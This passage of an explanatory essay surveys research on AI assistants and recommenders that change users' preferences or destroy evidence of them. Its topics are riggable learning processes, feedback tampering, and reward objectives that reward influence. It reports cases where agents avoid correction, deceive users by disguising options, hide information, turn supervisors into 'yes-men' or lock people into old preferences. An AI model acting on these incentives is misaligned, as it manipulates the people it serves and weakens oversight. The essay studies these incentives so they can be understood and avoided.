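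Suppose the assistant will serve the user's original taste ten times and earn one point each time it picks the right kind. If it can find out the taste first, it will earn 10. If it has to guess, and A-lovers and B-lovers are equally common, it will earn 5 on average. Now suppose it can also take an action that earns g points immediately but converts the user before the assistant has learned anything. Taking this action earns g + 5 on average, so erasing the evidence is optimal whenever g is above 5.

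The threshold is often lower:

| Case | Value with the evidence | Value without it | Erasure is optimal if the gain exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally likely tastes | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| The assistant can observe only one free choice | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Everyone values a third kind of music at 0.7 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 90% of users are A-lovers | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Each song counts 90% as much as the one before | 6.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
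| Each song counts half as much as the one before | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The last two rows show the effect of discounting, a common way of giving later rewards less weight. An assistant that expected to serve the user forever and did not discount would refuse any one-off gain, however large. If each song counts 90% as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth only 10 with the evidence and 5 without, so the threshold is 5 again.

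These figures are averages, and the losses are uneven. If 90% of users are A-lovers and the assistant guesses A for everyone, the A-lovers lose nothing, but each B-lover loses all ten points.

Erasure in these cases is correct by the assistant's own standard, which is the user's original reward function. If the immediate gain is worth 6 points to that user, it is hard to object. The danger is that the assistant miscalculates and cannot undo the result. For example, an assistant that expects to serve a user ten times but actually serves them a hundred times would lose 50 points to gain 6.

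The assistant also has to know that its suggestions convert people. If it thinks conversion has only a 10% chance, it will count the expected loss as 0.5 points instead of 5. If it assumes that θ never changes, which is the assumption in most assistance games, it will count the loss as zero, so any gain will be enough to justify the suggestion. After a converted B-lover plays A three times, it will then be 98.5% sure that the person has always loved A.

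More data would not correct this error. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent never observes the intended reward function, so it cannot learn from experience how the user's behaviour relates to it. The designer has to specify that relation. The usual assumption, that the user acts more or less rationally in pursuit of the intended task, does not hold for data that the agent has tampered with.

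The strongest guarantees for assistance games also fail if preferences can depend on earlier rounds. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* proves this for an adversary who sees all earlier rounds before choosing the human's next preference. In the game in the proof, the assistant has to name the human's preference, but the human has one fewer signal than there are possible preferences. With three possible preferences, the adversary can always choose one that the pair will get right at most half the time. In hindsight, some fixed strategy would have been right at least two thirds of the time, so the pair falls short by at least a sixth of a point per round, however long they play. An assistant's side effects on preferences are unlikely to be as harmful as this adversary's choices, so real assistants may do much better, but the existing guarantee doesn't cover them.

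### When the answer determines the goal

The assistant above has a fixed goal and only needs to find out what it is. In other designs, the agent's reward function is whatever its learning process produces, so an agent that changes what the process produces also changes its own goal.

An early thought experiment, *Cake, or death!*, shows how such an agent can come to avoid learning. The agent thinks it equally likely that it should value giving people cake or giving them death. It can produce one cake or three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer which is right without giving anything up. In the simplest design, it scores every future outcome by its present mixture of values, so one cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. If it asks, it will produce whichever the programmer names, for an average of 1. It can get 1.5 by producing three deaths without asking, so it doesn't ask.

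The obvious fix is to score each outcome by the values that the programmer's answer would establish. Asking is then worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2, so the agent asks. But if the agent works out that the programmer would say "cake", asking is worth only 1. Producing three deaths without asking is still worth 1.5, because the agent's values change only when it hears the answer, so the agent doesn't ask. The proposed solution is "conservation of expected correctness", which requires that, whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to assign to each set of values afterwards equals the probability it assigns now.

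Everitt and colleagues call it "feedback tampering" when an agent interferes with the feedback that trains its reward function. In their example, a robot moves rocks and diamonds to a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function rewards rocks until the robot passes the user, who corrects the function. The robot can also step on tiles that alter the reward function directly. A standard agent, which maximises whatever reward it will receive, makes both objects rewarding and collects both.

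Scoring plans by the present reward function removes the incentive to alter the tiles, but the agent may then resist correction. If it foresees that the user's correction would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and collects rocks. If it plans as though its present reward function will always apply, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets the correction and collects diamonds. But it also has no reason to seek the correction or to keep the user able to give it. The direct learner has reason to do both, and goes to the user as soon as it can if it knows that the user's feedback is trustworthy.

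### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues explain in general terms when an agent can steer what it learns. They describe a learning process by the probability P(R | h) that it assigns to each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. The average of the reward functions, weighted by these probabilities, is the expected reward function. The process is "riggable" if the agent's choice of policy can change this average in expectation, and "unriggable" otherwise.

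"Uninfluenceable" is a stronger condition. It requires that the environment, which the agent does not control, fixes the probability of each reward function, and that the agent's history serves only as evidence about which environment it is in:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over the possible environments μ.

In the example of the child choosing a career, banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1, and the child adopts the reward function named by whichever parent it asks first. The learning process is uninfluenceable if the parents are certain to agree, and riggable if the mother is certain to say banker and the father doctor.

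Now suppose that each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The chance of hearing "banker" is 1/2 whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable, but it is not uninfluenceable. Take the environment in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who hears the mother say "banker" becomes certain of banking, so banking would have to be right in every environment where she gives that answer, including this one. Medicine would also have to be right in this environment, because the father would say "doctor", but no single fact about the environment can make both careers certain.

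Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent cannot expect evidence about a fixed fact to move its beliefs in a chosen direction. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, they can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history, if the set of possible environments is large enough. In the example with independent parents, RB is the banker reward function and RD is the doctor one. The construction assigns 3/2 RB − 1/2 RD to the environment where both parents say banker, and 1/2 RB + 1/2 RD to those where they disagree. A child who hears one parent say banker can't tell which of these cases applies, and the average of their reward functions is RB.

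An agent can still exploit a process that is merely unriggable. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent earns its reward if it wins. Before the toss, the agent can invert its reward so that it earns it if the opponent wins. White and black are still equally likely to be the rewarded side, so the average is unchanged. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent inverts its reward.

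*Uninfluenceable learning agents* describes agents that randomise their preferences when real learning is slow. A music assistant that takes its goal from the user's next answer could toss a coin to decide whether to convert the user to A or B. Half of users would say A, as before, but their answers would no longer be evidence of θ0. According to *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, processes that are unriggable but influenceable are unstable, and extra information generally makes them riggable. The child with independent parents can rig the outcome after overhearing that the mother would say banker and the father doctor.

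Riggable processes can lead an agent to choose something that is worse under every reward function it is considering. Suppose the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor. Whichever parent the child asks, it scores 10 under the banking reward function and 1 under the medical one, except that asking the mother loses one point under both. The child expects to be judged by the reward function it learns, so it would get 9 by asking the mother and 1 by asking the father. It therefore asks the mother, even though asking the father would have scored one point more under both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an agent acting optimally under an unriggable process never does it, and that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions that preserves weighted averages would make the optimal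 agent do it.

### Agents that ask the wrong questions

Armstrong and colleagues tested agents on a version of the career problem in a 4 × 3 grid. The father is one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother is two squares east. Money lies directly north and a stethoscope directly south, and entering either square ends the episode. The money gives a reward of 10 under the banker reward function, and the stethoscope gives 1 under the doctor reward function. Each move subtracts 0.1. The first parent the agent visits determines its reward function, and until then the two functions each have probability 1/2.

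The standard agent uses this learning process unchanged. A "counterfactual" agent tries to maximize the reward function it would have learned if it had gone straight to the mother, so her answer determines its goal. The researchers trained both agents with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

When the mother was certain to say banker and the father doctor, the counterfactual agent went straight to the money and earned 9.9. The standard agent first walked to the mother and back, and earned 9.5. Her answer was predictable, but the agent's reward function changed only after it had visited her.

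When both parents were certain to say doctor, the standard agent did not ask. Without an answer, its reward function stayed an equal mixture of the two, and collecting the money scored 10/2 − 0.1 = 4.9. Asking would have left it with only the small reward for medicine. Under the correct reward function, the standard agent earned −0.1, while the counterfactual agent fetched the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

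When the parents' answers were independent, the standard agent asked the father because he was closer, and scored 5.2 by its own measure. Its true score was 5.2 when the parents agreed and −0.3 when they disagreed, for an average of 2.45. The counterfactual agent made the longer trip to the mother and scored 5.0. When the parents were certain to agree, both agents asked the father and scored 5.2.

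The problems have only 36 combinations of position and belief. Asking the mother is correct only because the researchers chose a default that leads to her, and asking the father would have been correct if the default had led to him. The experiments are better evidence that simple learners come to act on these incentives than that the incentives matter much in larger systems.

### The reward that someone would have stated

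The counterfactual agent illustrates a method that can make any learning process uninfluenceable. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent told to maximise the reward function that someone will put in an envelope in an hour can write its own. An agent told to maximise what someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on gains nothing by doing this, because what it writes is not evidence of what that person would have written.

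The construction starts with a default policy. For each possible environment μ, it computes which histories this policy would produce and which reward function the original process would assign after each. Weighting these reward functions by the probabilities of their histories gives P(R | μ), which depends on the environment and the default policy but not on what the agent actually does. For the music assistant, the default policy might be to make no suggestions for a month. The assistant's goal would then be to serve the taste the user would have shown under that policy.

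The agent must therefore predict the outcome of a policy it may not be following. Everitt and colleagues say it can learn to do so if the processes that produce the user's feedback are learnable, stable, and the same in the actual and hypothetical cases. But knowing how people in general would respond may not be enough, because a music assistant that has already converted a user still can't tell which kind of user it is predicting for.

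The method can also work against users who change their minds for good reasons. Everitt and colleagues note that the agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the default policy. This could happen when a user corrects the agent because they saw it make a mistake. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance. *Optimisation in manipulating humans* raises the more basic difficulty that it is not fully clear how to define counterfactual preferences.

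### A learner that does not steer can still erase

Suppose an agent must maximise the reward function that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago. If it burns the envelope unread, it will never know what the person wrote. But burning it does not change what they wrote or push the agent's beliefs towards an easier goal, so this learning process is uninfluenceable.

A posterior that never changes satisfies the definition of uninfluenceable learning, as does one that reaches the truth. If nothing in a history h distinguishes the possible environments, P(μ | h) equals the prior probability of each environment μ, and the formula returns the prior probability of each reward function.

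In the music assistant example, suppose both tastes are equally likely. If the assistant watches for long enough, its probability that the user originally loved A will end near 1 for half of users and near 0 for the rest. If it sees one free choice, the probability will be 0.8 or 0.2. If it converts everyone first, the probability will stay at 0.5. The average is 0.5 in every case, and an unriggable process only has to preserve that average, but conversion removes the spread around it.

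Only the value of information, therefore, deters an uninfluenceable learner from destroying evidence, and that value can be small. In the grid with independent parents, the counterfactual agent earns 5.0 by asking the mother first and would expect 4.9 if it went straight for the money. If an action silenced the mother permanently and took no extra move, a bonus of just over 0.1 for that action would make silencing her optimal. If the penalty for each move were more than 0.125 instead of 0.1, the agent would not ask her even without a bonus.

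Some changes to a person destroy evidence about nearly everything they want. *Optimisation in manipulating humans* considers detecting manipulation by checking whether small changes in the AI's objective would greatly change people's final values. This check would catch an AI that turns people into fanatics for a particular goal. But it would miss an AI that turns someone into a "yes-man" who agrees with any suggestion, because a yes-man would be useful to AIs with many different objectives. A yes-man would agree regardless of what they originally wanted, so their agreement is no evidence of θ0.

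*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) removes one incentive to turn a supervisor into a yes-man by having agents ask for approval of an action chosen separately from the one they carry out. If tampering affects the answers to all questions equally, an action that corrupts the supervisor gains no extra approval for doing so. But an agent that created a yes-man for some other reason, or by accident, would still receive useless feedback from then on.

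### Hiding information from the user

Information can also flow from the assistant to the human. Emmons and colleagues ask whether an assistant that fully shares the human's goals would ever reduce what the human can observe, and they find three incentives to do so. Their results concern the human's observations of the world, whereas the music assistant destroys its own evidence about the human's preferences.

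One reason for an assistant to hide information from a user is to communicate something that only the assistant has information about. Suppose a user looks up the available versions of a software package, and only the assistant has information about which ones work with the user's other software. If it can't tell the user, its best move is to hide the incompatible versions. This incentive disappears if the assistant has no private information or can send the user unlimited messages.

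Emmons and colleagues reconcile the hidden versions with the theorem that information is never harmful by looking at the assistant's whole policy. A user who knows that the assistant hides only incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. They prove that some optimal pair of policies always exists in which the assistant's policy, taken as a whole, does not interfere with what the human observes. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), giving either player more information never lowers the players' best shared payoff, but giving the human more can lead the assistant to defer less.

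A second incentive comes from human error. Suppose a user must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual gives the better setting's exact value, while a short summary only identifies which setting is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when options are close in value, using the same kind of formula as standard RLHF. With the formula's β set to 1, the summary leads to an average reward of 3.93 and the manual to 3.86, because users who learn that the difference is only 1 choose wrongly more than a quarter of the time. A user who made no mistakes would average 4 with either, so the incentive would disappear.

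In a simulation with five products, Emmons and colleagues varied how randomly the human chose and how much private information the assistant had. The human could see one component of each product's value, and the assistant could see the other component for some of the products. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which meant it made the choice itself. As the human became more reliable, hiding products destroyed more useful information. When the assistant had no private information, it did worse with every product it hid.

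The remaining incentive is to find out what the human wants. Suppose a user is choosing between two computers with ordinary processors, and the assistant will later have to choose for her between an ordinary computer and one with graphics processors. The assistant can disguise one of the ordinary computers as a graphics machine and watch which she picks, so a learner that values evidence about her preferences has a reason to deceive her. This incentive disappears if the user plays optimally, using her choice as a code for her wider preferences, or if she and the assistant can exchange messages. Everitt and colleagues give a cruder example of an agent seeking evidence about preferences, in which it forcefully interrogates the user.

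## Which preferences the system is asked to satisfy

The music assistant has a reason to protect its evidence only if its task is to serve the user's original taste. Many real systems have a different task. A recommender trained on clicks is rewarded for matching whatever the user likes when they click, even if its own recommendations created that taste.

### A model in which the reward function changes

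Carroll and colleagues built their model to compare such tasks. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard way to describe an agent that acts step by step. In the standard version, the agent's action and the present state of the world determine how likely each next state is, and one fixed reward function scores every step. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them, one for each value of θ, and let the action affect θ as well:

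T(next state, next θ | present state, present θ, action).

Their θ covers everything in a person's mind that affects how they evaluate outcomes, including moods and beliefs, because existing reward-learning methods cannot reliably separate these from preferences.

Any θ can be used to score any step, including steps at which the person had a different θ, and what the system should do may depend on which θ is used. A problem is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is optimal under every θ that the person could reach.

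Bob, the man in their conspiracy-theory example, believes the theories only for as long as the system keeps showing them. Each action changes his preferences from the next step, and his scores for one step are:

| The system's action | Scored by Bob's natural preferences | Scored by his preferences as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

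Over ten steps, doing nothing at every step is worth 100 by his natural preferences and −1,000 by the others. Constant exposure is worth −1,000 by his natural preferences and 1,000 by the others. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, so the problem is ambiguous.

Scoring each step by what Bob wants at that step still favors exposure over three or more steps. Exposure scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each later step, for a total of 100n − 200 over n steps, while doing nothing scores 10n. Doing nothing leads 20 to 0 over two steps, but exposure leads 100 to 30 over three, and its lead keeps growing.

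A defender of this scoring might say that if the change were so bad, natural Bob would have scored exposure far below −100 when the system had a long time to run. Carroll and colleagues answer that the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own score, and the two would keep trying to outweigh each other. Adding the scores also assumes that a point means the same to both.

The scoring can favour influencing a person even when their original and influenced preferences both favour inaction. In another example, a person originally scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and after being influenced scores them at 25 and 20. Over ten steps, constant inaction scores a total of 50, while influencing the person at every step but the last scores 185, because the influenced person gives both options higher scores.

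The scores also don't determine which preferences are right when the two sets conflict. Carroll and colleagues give exactly the same scores as Bob's to Diana, who is on the couch scrolling on her phone. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Many people would side with natural Bob but with energised Diana, and no general rule based only on the scores and transitions can do both.

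Doing nothing for one step would make Bob's original preferences observable again. But if a system scored by his current preferences pauses for one step and then resumes, it gets −100 twice instead of 100 twice, a loss of 400.

### Why long horizons favour influence

Carroll and colleagues prove that the incentive in Bob's case is fairly general. Their theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions, no randomness and two possible preferences, the original and the influenced. It assumes that one particular action, in a state the system can reach, changes the original preference into the influenced one, and that nothing changes it back.

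The theorem compares long-run averages of reward per step, where the person's current preferences score each step. Suppose that some policy, starting just after the influence, achieves a higher average than any policy that never influences the person. Then, for every sufficiently long horizon, all policies that maximise the total reward influence the person. (The horizon is the number of steps over which the system adds up reward.)

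This holds because the system has to influence the person only once and benefits at every step afterwards. It may lose a great deal while getting into position and changing the person, but that loss is fixed. If the average gain is ε per step, the advantage after h steps is roughly εh minus the loss. This advantage eventually becomes positive, however small ε is. The one-way assumption ensures that the person never changes back, so the system never incurs the loss again.

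The condition about averages fails for the A/B user if the assistant knows the user's taste. A B-lover who hears B is as satisfied as an A-lover who hears A, so conversion brings no lasting gain. Conversion becomes attractive in the music case when the assistant does not know the user's taste, because the assistant can change the taste instead of learning it.

### Eight ways to score the same history

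Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, some of them implicit in existing training methods. They assume that the system knows every reward function and how preferences change, so they do not ask what evidence each objective would require. The last column of the table is therefore an inference from their definitions. It applies to a system that must use the objective after it may already have influenced the person.

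| Objective, and whose preferences count | Influence it rewards | Evidence about original preferences it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward: the person's preferences at each step | Changes towards preferences that give higher scores | None |
| Final reward: their preferences at the end | Any change that makes them approve, in retrospect, of everything the system did | None |
| Initial reward: their preferences at the start | Keeping them as they were, or changing them where that serves the starting preferences | The original preferences themselves |
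| Natural shifts reward: the preferences they would have had at each step under the inaction policy | Whatever those hypothetical preferences favour | Enough to predict how the original preferences would have developed |
| Constrained real-time reward: their preferences at each step, provided these develop as they would have under inaction | None | Enough to check that condition |
| Myopic reward: their present preferences, ignoring all later steps | Influence that pays immediately | None |
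| Privileged reward: one set of preferences that the designer selects | Whatever the selected preferences favour | None, unless the selection depends on what the person originally wanted |
| ParetoUD: all the preferences they could come to have | Only changes that leave none of these preferences worse served than under inaction | A list of what they might have wanted, but not which item was true |

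Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time come closest to real-time reward. Standard RLHF for chatbots resembles final reward if each word counts as a step, because the rater judges the answer after reading it, when it may already have swayed them. If each whole reply counts as a step, the same training looks myopic. Learning a reward model once and then training a chatbot on it over long conversations would be close to initial reward.

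These matches depend on strong assumptions, for example that the system can tell a rater's state of mind from the context. If the assumptions fail, Carroll and colleagues expect training to produce a mixture of many people's preferences at many moments. This mixture would be a privileged reward function that nobody chose and that may not describe any one person's preferences.

ParetoUD first requires a policy to be unambiguously desirable (UD), meaning that it scores at least as high as inaction under every reachable preference. Among the policies that pass, the system must pick one that it cannot improve under one preference without making it worse under another. For example, Taylor cannot decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all rate staying undecided as the worst outcome, so the assistant may push Taylor toward either career.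 In Bob's case, only inaction passes.

ParetoUD can protect an original preference that the system has never identified. Suppose there are two kinds of music, A and B, and that under inaction users pick their own songs and choose their favourite kind 80% of the time. Ten songs are then worth 8 by the user's own taste and 2 by the other taste. Converting everyone to A and playing only A is worth 0 by a taste for B, which is less than under inaction, so ParetoUD forbids it whether or not the user originally loved B. For the same reason, it forbids playing only A to a user who has always loved A, as long as B is on the list of possible tastes. Someone has to draw up that list before the system influences any users, because a list of the tastes that a converted user might still have would leave out B.

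### Current preferences give the evidence no value of its own

Suppose again that the assistant earns a point for each of ten songs that matches the user's taste. It can first either convert everyone to A or watch the user choose freely.

| What the assistant does first | Points by current preferences | Points by original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Converts everyone to A, then plays A | 10 | 5 |
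| Watches one free choice, then plays that kind | 8 | 8 |
| Watches until it is certain, then plays the favourite | 10 | 10 |

The 5 is an average over equal numbers of A-lovers and B-lovers. Judged by current preferences, conversion scores higher than a single observation and the same as complete knowledge. If watching until the system is certain loses any points, even a tenth of one, conversion is strictly best.

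Evidence about θ0 is useful to an assistant scored this way only because it reveals the current taste. After conversion the assistant knows the current taste anyway, so losing the evidence doesn't lower its score. It therefore lacks the deterrent that an assistant serving θ0 has.

### Why original preferences are no simple cure

Scoring by θ0 restores that deterrent. Carroll and colleagues show two ways in which the system can still have an incentive to influence the person, even though the person's later preferences no longer count.

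A system that optimizes for a person's initial preferences can trap him in them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he first uses the system, the policy that maximizes initial reward keeps him one. If he recovered his natural outlook by chance, the system would act to change him back. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Retraining the system on Bob's latest preferences might not help, because by then he would ask for more of the same. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learned what a client, Charlie, approved of at the outset might keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that he would otherwise have come to question.

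Lock-in can also mean preventing people from trying things. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a player can put onions in pots or serve finished dishes, and doing either job makes the player like it more. If the player initially likes only serving, a robot scored by those initial preferences has a reason to block access to the pots, because putting even one onion in a pot would make the player like both jobs equally.

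Simulations and a mathematical analysis in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* give a sense of how the cost of an outdated target grows. Each user in the model learns from changing surroundings at rate w, while an assistant pulls the user towards its own estimate of their values with strength α. The assistant updates this estimate at rate λ. If the surroundings drift by v per step, the user ends up trailing behind them by

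v(α + λ) / (λw).

With the simulations' default values of w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, a user trails by 20 steps' worth of drift if the assistant exerts no pull. A pull of 0.1 doubles this lag to 40, and a pull of 0.5 raises it to 120. With a pull of 0.1, updating faster by raising λ to 0.5 cuts the lag from 40 to 24. After a sudden large change in the surroundings, a simulated population with a pull of 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with a pull of 0.5 remained badly adapted and kept using its assistants heavily. The model assumes that the surroundings determine which values are best for the user, so any lag is harmful by definition. It therefore shows how an assistant can slow a change, but not whether the change is for the better.

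Faster updating makes θ0 harder to recover later. The assistant's estimate is a moving average, so the weight of its first estimate shrinks at every step. That weight takes about 50 steps to fall to 0.5% with λ = 0.1, but only eight with λ = 0.5. An assistant can update quickly to avoid lock-in and still preserve the evidence, but only if it also stores its old estimates.

Scoring by original preferences can also lead a system to change the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit (1984), in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. Left alone, he never pursues it. An assistant scored by his initial preferences encourages him until he becomes a poet. He then hates the life, but the assistant keeps him at it, which loses 10 points per step by his new preferences. Natural shifts reward gives the same result, because Derek would have kept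 his ambition without the assistant. So an assistant that faithfully serves a person's original preferences may leave none of them in place, and if it has kept no record, nobody can infer Derek's ambition from what he now wants.

After a complete conversion, an assistant that maximizes initial reward may have no basis for choosing between A and B, because A, B and any mixture of them have the same expected value. If the catalogue also contains the third kind of music, which everyone values at 0.7 but which was never anyone's favourite, the assistant does best by playing that. A user who now loves A would give ten of those songs 7 points, compared with 10 points for ten A songs. The assistant gives up 3 points by current preferences to guard against an original taste for B that this user may never have had.

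In a more flexible version of initial reward, the system plans at each step as though the person's present preferences will last, acts, and then plans again with whatever preferences the person has next. It would encourage Derek to become a poet and stop encouraging him once he hated it. It would also avoid converting a B-lover, because the person still has the original taste when the system decides. But if a conversion happened anyway, the system would adopt the new taste at the next step and from then on have no use for evidence of the old one.

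### Shorter horizons

If long horizons favour influence, designers might shorten them. Shorter horizons remove some incentives to influence people. A system that plans over two steps has no reason to convert Bob, and a system cannot learn in training to influence people in ways that take more steps than a training episode.

But a system with a short horizon can also miss the harm its influence does later. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a misleading headline brings more immediate reward than real news but makes the reader distrust later recommendations. A recommender that plans only one step ahead chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon avoids it until the last step. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Carroll and colleagues warn that a longer horizon might also let the same recommender learn to make users addicted.

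The best policy can switch more than once as the horizon grows. In a problem that Carroll and colleagues constructed to show this, inaction earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. With a horizon of one step, the system cannot change the person. With two to five steps it can, but inaction scores higher. Influence is optimal for horizons of six to 15 steps, and inaction is optimal again from 16 onwards. A designer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 would find no incentive to influence the person at either.

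A system's horizon can also be hard to identify. A recommender may seem short-sighted because it chooses each video separately, but it may choose the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. That prediction includes what the user and the recommender will do next. Carroll and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, the recommender approaches the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would have found if the developers keep retraining the predictor on the resulting sessions.

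Shortening the horizon, like discounting, also weakens the reason to protect evidence. For an assistant that serves θ0, knowing the user's taste is worth 5 points over ten songs but only half a point over one. If a designer shortens the horizon to discourage influence, the assistant therefore loses fewer points when evidence is lost by accident. This matters most when the designer has also chosen to score by θ0.

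### Whether earlier or later preferences should count

Choosing between these objectives partly means choosing which of a person's preferences have authority. The system did not produce the earlier preferences, which is a reason to favor them, but later ones may rest on experience that the person could not have had in advance. Someone who has never had a child or lived abroad may struggle to judge the preferences they would acquire by doing so.

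Parfit raises problems for the view that the system should satisfy people's original preferences. When people lose a desire because they have changed their mind about what is worth wanting, he thinks it plausible that they can rationally ignore it, because it depended on a judgement they now reject. Other desires fade without such a change of mind. Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this whether or not he would still want it later. He then lost the desire without deciding that poetry mattered less. Most people, he says, would find it hard to believe that the old desire still gave him a strong reason to write poems.

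On this view, a converted B-lover may have no reason to listen to B today, because the taste has gone and the person can be content with A without thinking it the better music. An assistant that only had to choose what to play next could then do without θ0. But nobody can judge whether the assistant should have converted a particular user without knowing whether that user had a taste for B beforehand.

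Parfit does not give later preferences automatic authority either. In an example he takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, a young man values spontaneity and risk but expects to value security and status in twenty years. Parfit argues that if the young man thinks those future values worthless, it would be irrational for him to give them the same weight as his present ones. Parfit also allows that some changes of mind are corruptions, observing that many poets make worse and worse selections of their own work in successive editions.

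To tell a corruption from an improvement, an observer needs to know what the earlier judgement was and preferably why the person gave it up. The poets' earlier selections are still in print, so readers can compare them with the later ones. A person who remembers changing their mind can supply the same information. Nobody can apply Parfit's distinction if no memory or record survives, although the distinction still makes sense.

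Pettigrew, another philosopher, proposes that people whose values change should make decisions using a weighted average of what their past, present and expected future selves value. Giving past selves any weight requires knowing something about what they valued.

Tests for outside influence also differ in the evidence they need. Carroll and colleagues recount a proposal by Paul and Sunstein that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. This test requires no record of what they wanted before, and a converted B-lover who is happy with A would approve of the assistant's conversion. Pettigrew objects that a manipulative nudge can produce the approval that is supposed to justify it, and asks for people's agreement both before and after. ParetoUD extends this stricter test to long series of actions. Checking for agreement beforehand requires either a record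 from before the nudge or a reliable way to reconstruct one.

### Preferences that adapt to what is available

The idea that a preference can be suspect because of its origin is older than recommender systems. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster discusses the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since he does not want them. But he stopped wanting them because he could not have them. Elster describes this change as happening without the fox's awareness, unlike a Buddhist's deliberate effort to want less.

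Elster points out that if preferences adapt to anything, whatever we do will satisfy them, so the instruction to satisfy them gives no guidance. Likewise, in the music case, an assistant that can convert users in either direction earns 10 out of 10 whether it converts everyone to A and plays A or converts everyone to B and plays B.

To apply Elster's test, an observer has to know how a preference arose. Behavior alone may not show this, since a fox that stopped wanting grapes because it couldn't reach them and a fox that never wanted them both walk past the vine. Some philosophers would instead ask the agent, and accept an adapted preference if the agent endorses it on reflection. This doesn't require knowing the preference's history, but whatever changed the preference may also have changed the standard by which the agent now judges it. Breakey notes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic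 Insight* that few commentators are willing to dismiss adaptive preferences altogether. People who scale back their hopes after an injury, for example, may have good reason to do so, and a system that kept pursuing their earlier hopes might not be serving them.

A related test is how far people directed the change themselves. A change in someone's musical taste is legitimate if they sought out new music, listened to arguments about it and came to love it, but not if their app quietly removed the alternatives. By this standard, a system can do wrong by causing a change that bypasses the person's judgement or by preventing one they would have made themselves, as in lock-in.

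This test mostly requires evidence of what the system showed the person, what it left out and what the person knew about it. A log of recommendations could show that an app hid every B song, which would count against the app whatever its users originally liked. But the log alone would not show which users' preferences the app had changed, because users who had always preferred A saw the same recommendations. A record of someone's earlier preference, without the log, would show that they moved from B to A but not whether they were led there or changed on their own.

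### Preferences about preferences

People also have preferences about their own preferences, called meta-preferences. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that only these can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. Someone who enjoys a film but wishes they didn't has a guilty pleasure, while one of the two authors dislikes mushrooms and would like to enjoy them. A recommender that taught this author to like mushrooms would cause a change the author welcomes. Ashton and Franklin therefore object to methods that treat every departure from a "natural" course of preferences as suspect, including one that defines this course by how preferences would change under random recommendations.

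They also distinguish a wish to have a certain preference from a wish about how one's preferences change. A person might want to like classical music, and want to come to like it by learning about it rather than because an app kept playing it. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender that could predict its effect on users should ask for their consent first, somewhat as film ratings warn viewers before they watch. The eight objectives cannot express such wishes directly because each reward function in the model scores states and actions but not changes in preferences, a limitation that Carroll and colleagues acknowledge.

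Consent obtained in advance would preserve much of the evidence that a record would. If a B-lover says "I'd like to get into A" before the assistant suggests anything, the statement is evidence of what they liked and of what they wanted to like. Provided the statement survived, it could justify a complete conversion, even one that left no trace of the old taste in the user's behaviour.

Asking only afterwards is much weaker. Ashton and Franklin argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones. For example, a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. If so, a converted user might still be able to report that they never wanted to change. But Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could deliberately change the meta-preferences first, then the preferences with the user's approval, and they leave open how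 easy this would be. A user changed in both ways would say that they like A and are glad to like it, just as a lifelong A-lover would.

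## Experiments with simulated users

Bob's case shows that a system can gain by changing a person, but not that an actual training method would lead a system to do so. To test that, researchers use simulated users, programs that choose, rate or chat roughly as a person might. Researchers can read a simulated user's preferences at every step, which nobody can do with a real user, and rerun the same user under a different system.

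### Whether a learner finds the incentive

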